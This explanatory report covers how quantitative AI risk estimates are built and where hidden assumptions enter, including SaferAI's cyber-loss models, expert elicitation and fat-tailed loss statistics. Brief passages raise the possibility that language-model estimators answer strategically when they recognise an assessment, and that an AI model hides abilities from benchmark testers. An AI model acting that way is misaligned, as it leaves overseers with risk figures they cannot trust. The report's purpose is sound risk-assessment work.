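# Managing hidden model assumptions in quantitative AI risk estimates

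## What a quantitative AI risk estimate is and what it assumes

A quantitative AI risk estimate is a number for how likely AI is to cause some harm, how large that harm would be, or both. Examples include a yearly probability of catastrophe and an expected loss in dollars. Most estimates come from a risk model, a structured calculation that turns evidence and judgement into an estimate. The risk model is distinct from the AI model, which is the system whose risk is being estimated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places estimation after people have identified what could go wrong and before they decide whether to accept the risk. A decision based on the estimate therefore also relies on the estimate's assumptions.

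In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate is 0.15% a year without AI help, and 1.0% a year with help from AI systems that pass certain capability thresholds. Righetti converts the difference into about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion.

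The 1.0% figure holds only if a randomised trial shows that AI help enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory", and nobody adds safeguards in the meantime. The calculation then needs six inputs: how many people have the relevant training, what share of them could make the virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic (20%), and how many people would die if it did (2.5 million). Righetti keeps the last two the same with and without AI, so in this scenario AI changes the number of attacks but not their severity. The calculation excludes state programmes and anthrax.

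Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the yearly probability and 1,200 to 305,000 for yearly deaths. The median is 14,000 deaths, so half of the simulated values lie below that number. An expected loss is strictly an average, and the average here is well above the median because the range extends much further above the median than below it. If the simulated deaths follow a lognormal distribution (a common choice for skewed quantities) with this median and range, their average is about 58,000.

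Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.6% a year and 8,000 deaths, compared with 2,000 without AI. The difference matters because Righetti compares the result with the $100 billion threshold that OpenAI uses to define "severe harm". At Righetti's implied value of about $8 million per death, the reviewers' 6,000 extra deaths come to about $50 billion, which is below the threshold, while Righetti's own estimate is above it.

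### Four kinds of figure

Righetti's 1.0% is the output of a scenario model. To build one, a modeler writes down the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, gives each step a number and combines the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI-assisted cyberattacks. The main attraction of the approach is that a critic can dispute each input separately.

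Other figures come directly from specialists, through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Without either condition, the experts' figure is 0.3%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The results in Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, seem very different. In that study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to bring catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030.

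Different definitions of "catastrophic" probably explain much of the gap. The institute's panel considered an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. Noetel's experts used a far lower threshold, such as more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The definition also made a large difference within the institute's own panel, whose median expert gave 2% for the large catastrophe by 2050 and 62% for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the same year. Another limitation of elicited probabilities is that a critic cannot inspect each respondent's picture of how events would unfold and change one input. This also applies to the answers from the four AI models to which the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question in September 2026. Their median for 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' figure, and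 the individual answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

A failure rate extrapolated from tests also depends on assumptions, even though it looks like the most empirical kind of estimate. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests of a safeguard and sees no failure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a frequentist, who treats probability as observed frequency, may put the failure rate at zero, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate, will put it above zero. A true rate of one in 1,000 would still produce 3,000 clean tests about 5% of the time, so the tests cannot confidently exclude it. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Applying this calculation to real use assumes that the tests are independent of one another and resemble that use. For comparison, Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which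 prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing compliance by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure.

Some estimates contain no number. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) records that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk of harmful behaviour by its own models "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April 2026 and changed the rating to "low" in August. Each rating rests on a chain of judgements. Because "low" has no agreed numerical meaning, later events can hardly prove it wrong. Murray and colleagues make this complaint about qualitative predictions in general.

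### How the numbers combine

Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take this definition from the standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 and set beside it an older one by Kaplan and Garrick, for whom a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Murray and colleagues turn the idea into a product:

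risk per year = frequency of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

As an example with invented numbers, suppose attackers make 50 attempts a year. Each attempt must pass three steps, with success probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, so one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001). If each success costs $2 billion, the expected loss is 50 × 0.001 × $2 billion, or $100 million a year. If an AI model then doubles the attackers' chance of success at every step and also doubles the number of attempts, the expected loss rises sixteenfold, to $1.6 billion a year, even though each input has only doubled.

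The relation has a more general form, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives for a loss L that can only arise if an event E happens:

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

The expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. That average covers every outcome from a minor success to the worst case, so a few enormous losses can account for most of it.

In the example, no attack succeeds in about 95 years out of 100, and the loss in those years is zero. The loss is $2 billion in nearly all the other years, and no year has a loss of $100 million.

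### Distributions, quantiles and value at risk

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically lie from the average. The best-known distribution is the Gaussian, or bell curve, whose shape depends only on its average and standard deviation. About 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the average and 95% within two, and the probability of outcomes further out falls extremely fast. If a company's yearly losses followed a Gaussian curve with an average of $100 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, a loss above $160 million would occur about once in 740 years, and one above $200 million about once in 3.5 million years.

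The tail of a distribution is the part that covers rare, extreme outcomes. In a fat tail, the probability of larger losses falls so slowly that extreme outcomes account for most of the total or average loss. A loss of twice the average may not be unusual in such a distribution.

A quantile is the value that a given share of outcomes does not exceed. Banks use a quantile of losses called value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. In the example of the 50 attempts, the one-year value at risk is zero at the 95% level, because the chance of a year without a successful attack is just over 95%. At the 99% level, it is $2 billion. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who picks the 95% level has in effect decided to ignore the one event that the calculation was meant to assess.

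A loss figure can be uncertain for two separate reasons. Aleatory uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains even when every probability is known exactly, as with dice. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the probabilities themselves. Suppose specialists think that the success rate per attempt could lie anywhere from one in 5,000 to one in 200. The expected loss then lies between $20 million and $500 million a year, and that range may well appear in a summary beside the central estimate of $100 million. No actual year would produce a loss in that range, since every year brings either no loss or a loss of at least $2 billion. It is easy to mistake such a range for the span of possible losses. Murray and colleagues, for instance, state that all the randomness in their simulations comes from uncertainty about parameters.

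Someone also has to make a policy choice about which end of the range to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes both options for a harm such as a chatbot causing a user to self-harm. Using an upper quantile of the probability is more cautious, while using a lower one avoids imposing unnecessary requirements on developers. Readers can't tell from the resulting single number which choice was made.

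### Model risk and how assumptions drop out of view

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions that rest on a wrong or misused model. A model can be misused even when its mathematics is correct. For example, Righetti's figure covers one narrow route to a biological attack, so an official who treated it as an estimate of all biological risk would be misusing it.

A hidden assumption is a premise that affects an estimate but isn't stated alongside it. The technical paper may state it plainly, and it may still be missing by the time anyone acts on the number. For example, the threshold in Noetel's abstract can be met by either deaths or financial losses. The news summary in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with mass harm "that could kill millions" and leaves out the $100 billion alternative. This makes the estimate appear to cover only deadly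 disasters, although a purely financial one would also have met the experts' threshold.

Time horizons are just as easy to get wrong. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade", then a few lines later restates this as a chance of destruction by 2030. Shortening the period from ten years to a little over four while keeping the same 10% more than doubles the implied yearly risk. The people who run a survey can make this mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline finding is a "roughly 5x" increase in catastrophe risk if AI progresses rapidly. That fits its medians for 2050 (1% against 5%) and 2100 (2% against 10%), but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%.

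Conditions can get lost without anyone concealing them. A headline has no room for the conditions stated in a paper, and someone applying a threshold checks only whether the number is above or below it. Some assumptions were never written out as sentences and are only implicit in the arithmetic, for example in a multiplication sign or the words "per year".

### Tails, independence, stationarity and completeness

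Four assumptions of this kind matter most for estimates of catastrophic harm. One concerns the tail, the rare attacks that cause far larger losses than the rest. In the example, a successful attack costs $2 billion on average, but 99 in 100 might cost $1 billion and the other $101 billion. An expert who has studied twenty such attacks has most likely seen only $1 billion ones, and will put the average at half its true value.

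The product 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 is right if the three steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the probability of success at another, or if each percentage already takes success at the earlier steps into account. Suppose instead that skill decides everything, and that the 5% of attackers who can manage the hardest step can also manage the other two. Skill is then a common cause, a single condition that makes the steps succeed or fail together. One attempt in 20 succeeds instead of one in 1,000, and the expected loss is $5 billion a year, even though all three percentages are unchanged. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which they consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it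 evade detection.

Stationarity means that the process behind the data keeps the same probabilities over time. The figure of 50 attempts a year would normally come from past records, and using it for next year assumes that next year will be like the past. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes this assumption in a technical aside about its loss model, where the process that generates harmful events is "presumed homogeneous", meaning that events arrive at a constant average rate. But the losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so an analyst who carried the 2022 level forward would have underestimated the 2025 figure by about half.

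Finally, a total covers only the scenarios that the modellers listed. *Dark Speculation* argues that anticipating every pathway to harm is impossible, and omitting a scenario can make the total too low but never too high. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current methods may in practice produce lower bounds. A lower bound is still useful for comparing safeguards or finding the dominant route to harm, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a risk is below some limit. Modellers can account for missing routes with a "leak" term, which gives the harm some probability of occurring by a path outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the term's importance in a footnote but set it to zero for simplicity.

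## How a published model turns AI benchmark scores into expected cyber losses

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a paper by Murray and colleagues that sets out a method for turning AI test results into expected losses. The previous section's formula for yearly risk comes from this paper. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), uses the method to build nine risk models of cyberattacks.

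The method has six steps. The modellers choose attack scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate the factors for a world without AI, pick AI tests as indicators, ask experts how the factors would change with AI, and combine the answers by simulation. Both papers discuss their simplifications at length, so readers can trace most of the assumptions to where they enter the method.

### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

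SaferAI describes an attack by its actor, its target and its method. A scale from the research institute RAND sorts actors into five levels, from hobbyists to the top operations of the most capable states. Combining these levels with existing lists of targets and methods gives 560 scenarios. The team dropped the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and favoured those that had been common and in which AI seemed likely to help. Nine remained, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and on large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state.

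Each risk model has four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success in dollars. Separating actors from attempts makes it possible to tell whether AI draws in new attackers or speeds up existing ones. The probability of success breaks down into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. An attacker must complete every step, and each step either succeeds or fails. The calculation therefore leaves out partial success, such as when an intruder gets in but leaves traces that make later detection more likely.

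More detail does not always improve an estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who answers a broad question, such as whether a state would get into a network, can draw on knowledge of every way in. If the questions are narrow, the modellers have to list those ways themselves, and they will miss some. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, and then the combined figure does not describe a coherent attack.

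The baseline estimates each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. SaferAI took the data from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the trade press, and one expert reviewed each risk model. SaferAI acknowledges that the data are weak, because attackers reveal little beyond their successes and many victims stay silent. Much of the data also covers the last two or three years, when some attackers already had AI. SaferAI argues that this AI was too weak to matter, since one leading model solved only 5% of the tasks in a test of real software flaws as late as February 2025. This argument is less convincing for phishing, because a model can write a persuasive email without being able to find a software flaw. If the baseline already includes AI-assisted attacks, it is too high and the estimated increase due to AI is too small.

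### From test scores to uplift

The researchers call the increase due to AI "uplift". To link uplift to AI capabilities, they looked at about two dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and selected five. For Cybench, they measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had a language model rank the tasks and a human expert check part of the ranking. The risk model then uses the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve on each benchmark to represent its whole cyber ability.

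Experts translate benchmark results into the risk model's factors. They consider an AI model that can solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, assume that attackers have full access to it, and estimate, for example, how often a criminal group using it would complete a certain step of an attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between.

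One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert, and the work can take up to a month part-time. SaferAI therefore used human experts only for that scenario and used a language model to simulate the experts for the other eight.

The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty. The experts also differed greatly in whether they gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from everyone else's.

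### Combining the estimates

If an attack path has k required steps, the probability of completing it is the product of the step probabilities:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

SaferAI asks experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, so the steps need not be independent if the experts' estimates are in fact conditional.

If there are n alternative paths and any one of them is enough, the probability that at least one works is:

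P(success) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

Each bracket is the probability that one path fails. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that all the paths fail, assuming the paths are independent.

The following example uses both formulas. All its numbers are invented.

| Factor (invented numbers) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 |
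| First way in works | 10% | 15% |
| Second way in works | 5% | 10% |
| Next required step, given entry | 40% | 50% |
| Last required step, given the previous one | 50% | 60% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Without AI, the chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Multiplying by the probabilities of the two remaining steps gives a 2.9% chance of success per attempt. At 200 attempts a year, that makes 5.8 expected successes and an expected loss of $5.8 million. With AI, the same calculation uses 300 attempts a year and gives a 7.05% chance of success per attempt and an expected loss of about $25.4 million, 4.4 times as much.

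SaferAI also calculates how much each factor contributes to the uplift. Because the factors multiply, it compares the logarithms of their increases. In the example, the chance of success accounts for 60% of the uplift, the number of groups for 15%, and attempts and damage for about 12% each.

The real risk models use a probability distribution instead of each single number. For probabilities, SaferAI fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage, it uses a PERT distribution, which has a lower bound a, a most likely value m and an upper bound b, and whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. Using one expert per draw preserves any tendency that expert has to give high or low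 answers throughout. The spread of the results reflects only uncertainty about the average yearly loss.

### Results for the nine scenarios

Expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI models of October 2025, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found no single factor behind the increase, although the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. AI didn't consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The team also paired some scenarios to test whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, and the results for infrastructure were mixed.

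Phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift from the AI of October 2025, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people on which phishing depends. The authors acknowledge this gap. The largest reported effect therefore rests on an extrapolation from technical hacking tasks to persuasive writing. The extrapolation may be right, but the benchmark scores provide little evidence for it.

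In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell below the baseline. The authors give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would cause these attackers extra trouble and sometimes mislead them. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess doesn't fall.

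An invented example using the PERT formula shows how large the second effect can be. The baseline damage has a lower bound of $0.5 million, a most likely value of $1 million and an upper bound of $10 million, which gives an average of about $2.4 million. To account for AI, a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but narrows the bounds to $0.8 million and $2 million. The average drops to about $1.3 million, a fall of nearly half, even though the expert's estimate of damage from a typical attack rose by 20%.

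The authors call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results suitable for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. However, this distortion also affects comparisons between scenarios, because its size depends on how lopsided each scenario's baseline was, so the results may not be suitable for that use either.

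### Language models as simulated experts

The simulated experts were five instances of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to answer as a different cybersecurity specialist. They analysed a benchmark task, worked out what else an AI model able to solve it could probably do, and estimated the factor. A human expert checked all the values for plausibility.

SaferAI could compare simulated experts with human experts only on the ransomware scenario, which both had assessed. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates for quantities, by as much as 70%. Because the model multiplies these quantities, halving the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage reduces the expected loss to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of total uplift were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of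 ten. Their uncertainty also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems nobody has seen, while the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

No record exists of the losses that such AI models cause, so none of this proves the human experts right. However, the authors think that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk, and eight of the nine scenarios depend on their estimates. The simulated experts also clearly erred on some factors by predicting less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that this model could solve the easier ones too.

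Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper raises a more basic objection: the method is circular, because the estimators belong to the same family of systems as the AI whose risk they estimate. As these systems become more capable and better at recognising an assessment, their answers could become biased, or even strategic. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both an estimator and the model whose Cybench score defined the state of the art, so it was estimating how useful a model of roughly its own ability would be to criminals.

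There is no evidence that the language model understated the danger on purpose, and the prompt may explain part of the result. In the version they publish, Murray and colleagues tell the model to "account for real-world friction" because AI errors make failure more likely, and they tell it that it has been overconfident in the past. When the simulated experts cite friction as a reason AI would hinder a state's hackers, a reader can't easily tell whether they are making a judgement or repeating the instructions. Using five personas doesn't help much, since they share the same training and may share the same errors.

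The case for simulated experts is mainly practical, since few people know both AI and cyberattacks well, and nine full human studies would take a great deal of their time. SaferAI argues that language models are so much cheaper than human forecasters that they only need to match them to be useful, and it expects the models to improve. Jackson and colleagues don't want to exclude simulated experts, but ask for rigorous validation and methods that combine them with human experts. They add that officials may distrust a simulated expert's figure even if it is accurate.

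### Where the assumptions enter

The table lists the main assumptions in SaferAI's calculation. The two papers disclose all of them, and the last column gives the authors' comments. The authors judged the direction of some errors, and the direction of others follows from the arithmetic.

| Assumption | Where it enters | Likely error in the estimate | What the authors say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta and bounded PERT distributions describe the uncertainty | Every factor; average damage can't exceed a fitted upper bound | Too low if rare, enormous losses matter | Experts' ranges cover only the average, so tails need separate modelling |
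| The leak term, for paths not modelled, is zero | Probability of success | Too low | A simplification for initial work |
| Alternative paths are independent | Formula for "at least one path" | Too high if the same defences block several paths | Stated beside the formula |
| The number of actors doesn't vary with the chance of success | Multiplication of the factors | Too low, since success attracts attackers | They give this very example |
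| Conditions stay fixed for one year | All factors, including defences | Unclear: defenders and attackers both adapt | Attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders |
| Historically common scenarios represent the risk | Choice of the nine scenarios | Too low | Novel scenarios are probably a small share over 12 months |
| Attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model | Question put to the experts | Too high where safeguards work | Determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards |
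| Test scores reveal the AI model's full ability | Benchmark inputs | Too low if testers miss abilities or the AI model hides them | This could outweigh every other parameter |
| Simulated experts can replace human ones | Eight of the nine scenarios | Probably too low | Needs further validation |

Six of the nine assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The estimate still isn't a lower bound, because the other three can make it too high and nobody has measured how large the errors are.

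In the invented example, adding a 3% leak, meaning a 3% chance that attackers get in by a route outside the model, raises the expected loss without AI from $5.8 million to $6.8 million. If there is no leak but the second way in works only on targets where the first also works, the chance of entry is 10% and the expected loss falls from $5.8 million to $4 million.

The expected loss also depends on whether the number of attempts and the chance of success vary together. Suppose that, with AI, each is equally likely to be 50% higher or 50% lower than in the table. If they vary independently, the expected loss stays at $25.4 million. If they always rise and fall together, it is $31.7 million, because attempts are then most numerous when they are most likely to succeed. SaferAI's simulation may preserve part of this link, since each draw uses one expert's answers and one set of benchmark scores.

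The choice of scenarios is harder to quantify. Murray and colleagues mention AI worms, self-spreading programs that use AI, as an example of the novel threats that their selection tends to leave out. Six months later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) described a working proof of concept that devises its attacks as it spreads. Murray and colleagues could still be right about losses in the first 12 months, because this was only a laboratory demonstration, but it suggests that a list of scenarios can become outdated quickly.

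The nine scenarios also don't add up to total cyber risk. Each had to be narrow for experts to estimate it, and covering much more of the field would take many more risk models. SaferAI therefore provides no figure that an official could compare with a limit on total expected harm.

### A network built around a threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start instead with the limit that a company or regulator wants to enforce. AI crosses their sample threshold when it changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or when it shifts the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. They then break this threshold down into measurable variables. In their phishing example, these include how credible the messages are, how many of them defences detect and how quickly defenders adapt.

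The variables form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. Each variable has a few possible states, and the modeller specifies the probability of each state for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. New evidence about one variable then changes the probabilities of the others, including those that influence it. In an invented example, defenders are equally likely to adapt quickly or slowly, and a phishing campaign succeeds 10% of the time if they adapt quickly and 30% if they adapt slowly. The overall chance of success is then 20%. If a campaign succeeds, the probability that defenders are adapting slowly rises from 50% to 75%.

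SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones that can't support this kind of backward reasoning. Unlike the Berkeley network, they have no variable for the defenders' response, so users can estimate the effect of faster patching on risk only by changing other factors by hand.

SaferAI's approach produces an expected loss in dollars and shows which steps of an attack account for the increase. Jackson and colleagues propose outputs such as the probability that a risk is "high" or "intolerable", terms that someone still has to define. Their paper illustrates a procedure and doesn't offer a finished estimate. A full network would also need a lot of data. For example, a variable that depends on five others with four states each needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. They accept that there may not be enough evidence to fill in a complex network, and that some of the evidence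 comes from security companies with a commercial reason to exaggerate threats.

### Asking about one extreme event

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) considered only data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. They concluded that the main obstacle for attackers is developing "elite exploits", attack code that works against widely used software and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. Their risk model combines attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, using past cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters.

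The expert respondents considered a scenario in which widely available AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high in that scenario as without the capability. Median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. The respondents also disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

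Answers to the $10 billion question give decision-makers the probability of a loss above a stated size, which SaferAI's results lack. Murray and colleagues say in the companion paper that decision-makers may prefer this probability to an expected loss. Because the question is about the final outcome, respondents can also allow for defenders' reactions and for routes that no modeller has listed. But an outsider can't see whether they did so, or how much weight they gave to each consideration.

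The worm estimate is also conditional on AI providing the new capability. It doesn't include the probability that AI will do so, or the benchmark score that would show it has. SaferAI tries to supply that link, but none of its nine scenarios is a self-spreading worm, even though worms had caused enormous damage years before the study. Choosing scenarios by how common they are can leave out rare events that have already happened, and the one omitted here may cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

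## Assumptions about extreme losses

An analyst who lists the right scenarios can still miss most of the expected loss if the curve for the size of losses has too thin a tail. Finance has the longest record of this mistake, because markets produce new price changes every day and anyone can compare the curve with them.

### The Gaussian curve in finance

In 1900, the mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed that successive price changes are independent and follow a Gaussian curve. *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (Mandelbrot, 1963) explains the model's appeal. If daily changes are Gaussian, monthly and yearly changes are too, and only the standard deviation differs. It grows with the square root of time, so an analyst can estimate a year's standard deviation by multiplying a day's by about 16, the square root of 250 trading days. The model also seemed to be supported by the central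 limit theorem, under which the sum of many small, independent influences approaches a Gaussian curve if the influences have a finite variance (the square of the standard deviation).

Mandelbrot doubted that price changes have a finite variance. The estimated variance of Gaussian data settles down as the sample grows, but for cotton prices it kept jumping, even in samples that were very large by economic standards. He found that a curve with infinite variance fitted the daily changes of 1900–1905 and 1944–1958 and the monthly changes of 1880–1940. On that curve, the range of a year's price changes is about 26 times the range of a day's, compared with 16 times on a Gaussian curve.

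By 1915, economists had noticed that large price changes were more frequent than a Gaussian distribution predicts. A common response was to trace each large change to a specific cause and exclude those changes before fitting a curve to the rest. Mandelbrot objected that this makes any distribution look more Gaussian, and that there is often no visible gap between the "outliers" and the other data. An analyst who excludes NotPetya from cyber loss data as a freak event is doing the same thing.

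In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, Fama (1965) examined between 1,100 and 1,700 daily price changes for each of the 30 shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Every share had more very small and very large moves than a Gaussian distribution would produce. Under that distribution, a move of more than five standard deviations should occur about once every 7,000 years for any one share, but such moves occurred about once every three to four years. Fama counted 45 such moves across all 30 shares, compared with a Gaussian expectation of 0.02.

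### Twenty-five standard deviations

Gaussian models nevertheless remained common. On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%, bringing its loss over four days to 30.7%. *Critical Market Crashes* lists that four-day loss as the index's largest of the century. If the daily standard deviation is 1%, a round figure for a large share index, the one-day fall was more than 22 standard deviations.

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under a Gaussian curve, a loss of eight standard deviations should occur less than once in the history of the universe,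 and one of 25 about once in 10¹³⁵ years.

A Student t distribution gives very different answers. It is also bell-shaped, but it has fatter tails, and a number called its degrees of freedom sets how fat they are. With three degrees of freedom and the scale adjusted so that the standard deviation is 1, the probability of a loss beyond k standard deviations is:

P(loss > k) = 1/2 − (1/π) × [arctan k + k / (1 + k²)]

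For k = 5, this is about 0.0016, while the Gaussian probability is about 0.0000003. The table converts such probabilities into waiting times, assuming 250 trading days a year. The table includes only losses, so its Gaussian waiting time for five standard deviations is twice Fama's 7,000 years.

| Loss beyond | Gaussian: once in | Student t, three degrees of freedom: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 days | 49 days |
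| 3 standard deviations | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 standard deviations | 14,000 years | 2½ years |
| 10 standard deviations | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

The two curves are nearly equal at two standard deviations, so an analyst who checks a model against ordinary days will learn little about its tail.

The Student t curve raises the probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss by a factor of more than 10¹³². Dowd and colleagues mention fat tails only in a footnote, where they call them irrelevant because a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ would still leave such a loss practically impossible. But a fat tail alone does not explain Viniar's remark. If days are independent, two such losses in a row would occur only about once in 22 million years, even under the Student t curve. Goldman probably estimated its standard deviation from calmer times, which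 made it far too small for that August. Extreme days also cluster. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 1987 and 2008 account for 56% of all moves of five or more standard deviations in its record of the S&P 500.

Partners at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, had used a similar excuse, calling their loss a "10 sigma" event. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) rebuts this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A loss of ten standard deviations has a probability of about one in 10²³ under the Gaussian curve and one in 4,800 under the Student t curve above. After such a loss, someone who had given the Student t curve only one chance in a billion should consider it about 27 billion times as likely as the Gaussian. But the calculation compares only two candidates, and the loss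 would also strongly favor a Gaussian with a much larger standard deviation over the original one.

### Power laws

The tail of the Student t distribution approximately follows a power law, as does the curve that Mandelbrot fitted to cotton prices. In a power law with smallest loss m and exponent α, the probability that a loss X exceeds x is:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x of at least m

Each doubling of x divides this probability by 2^α, however large x already is. Suppose that m is $1 million and α is 1. Losses between $2 million and $4 million are half as likely as losses between $1 million and $2 million, but twice as large on average, so both groups add the same amount to the average loss. Each further doubling adds that amount again, without end, so the average is infinite. The average is finite only if α is greater than 1, in which case it equals αm / (α − 1). The variance depends on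 squared losses, which quadruple with each doubling, so it is finite only if α is greater than 2. Mandelbrot's exponent for cotton was 1.7, which gives a finite average but an infinite variance, so counting standard deviations is meaningless for such data.

If m is $1 million, the average loss is $1.5 million when α is 3, $3 million when α is 1.5 and $11 million when α is 1.1. An analyst can always calculate the average of a sample, even if the underlying distribution has no finite average, and the result will look stable until the next record loss changes it.

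### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk is the loss at which the worst cases begin, such as the worst 1% of years. It does not measure how far losses can exceed that threshold. Expected shortfall is the average loss within those worst cases. The table shows both measures for the earlier invented example, in which attackers make 50 attempts a year and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success.

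| Cost of a successful attack | Average yearly loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $2 billion | $100 million | $2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $1 billion, but $101 billion one time in 100 | $100 million | $1 billion | $6.1 billion |
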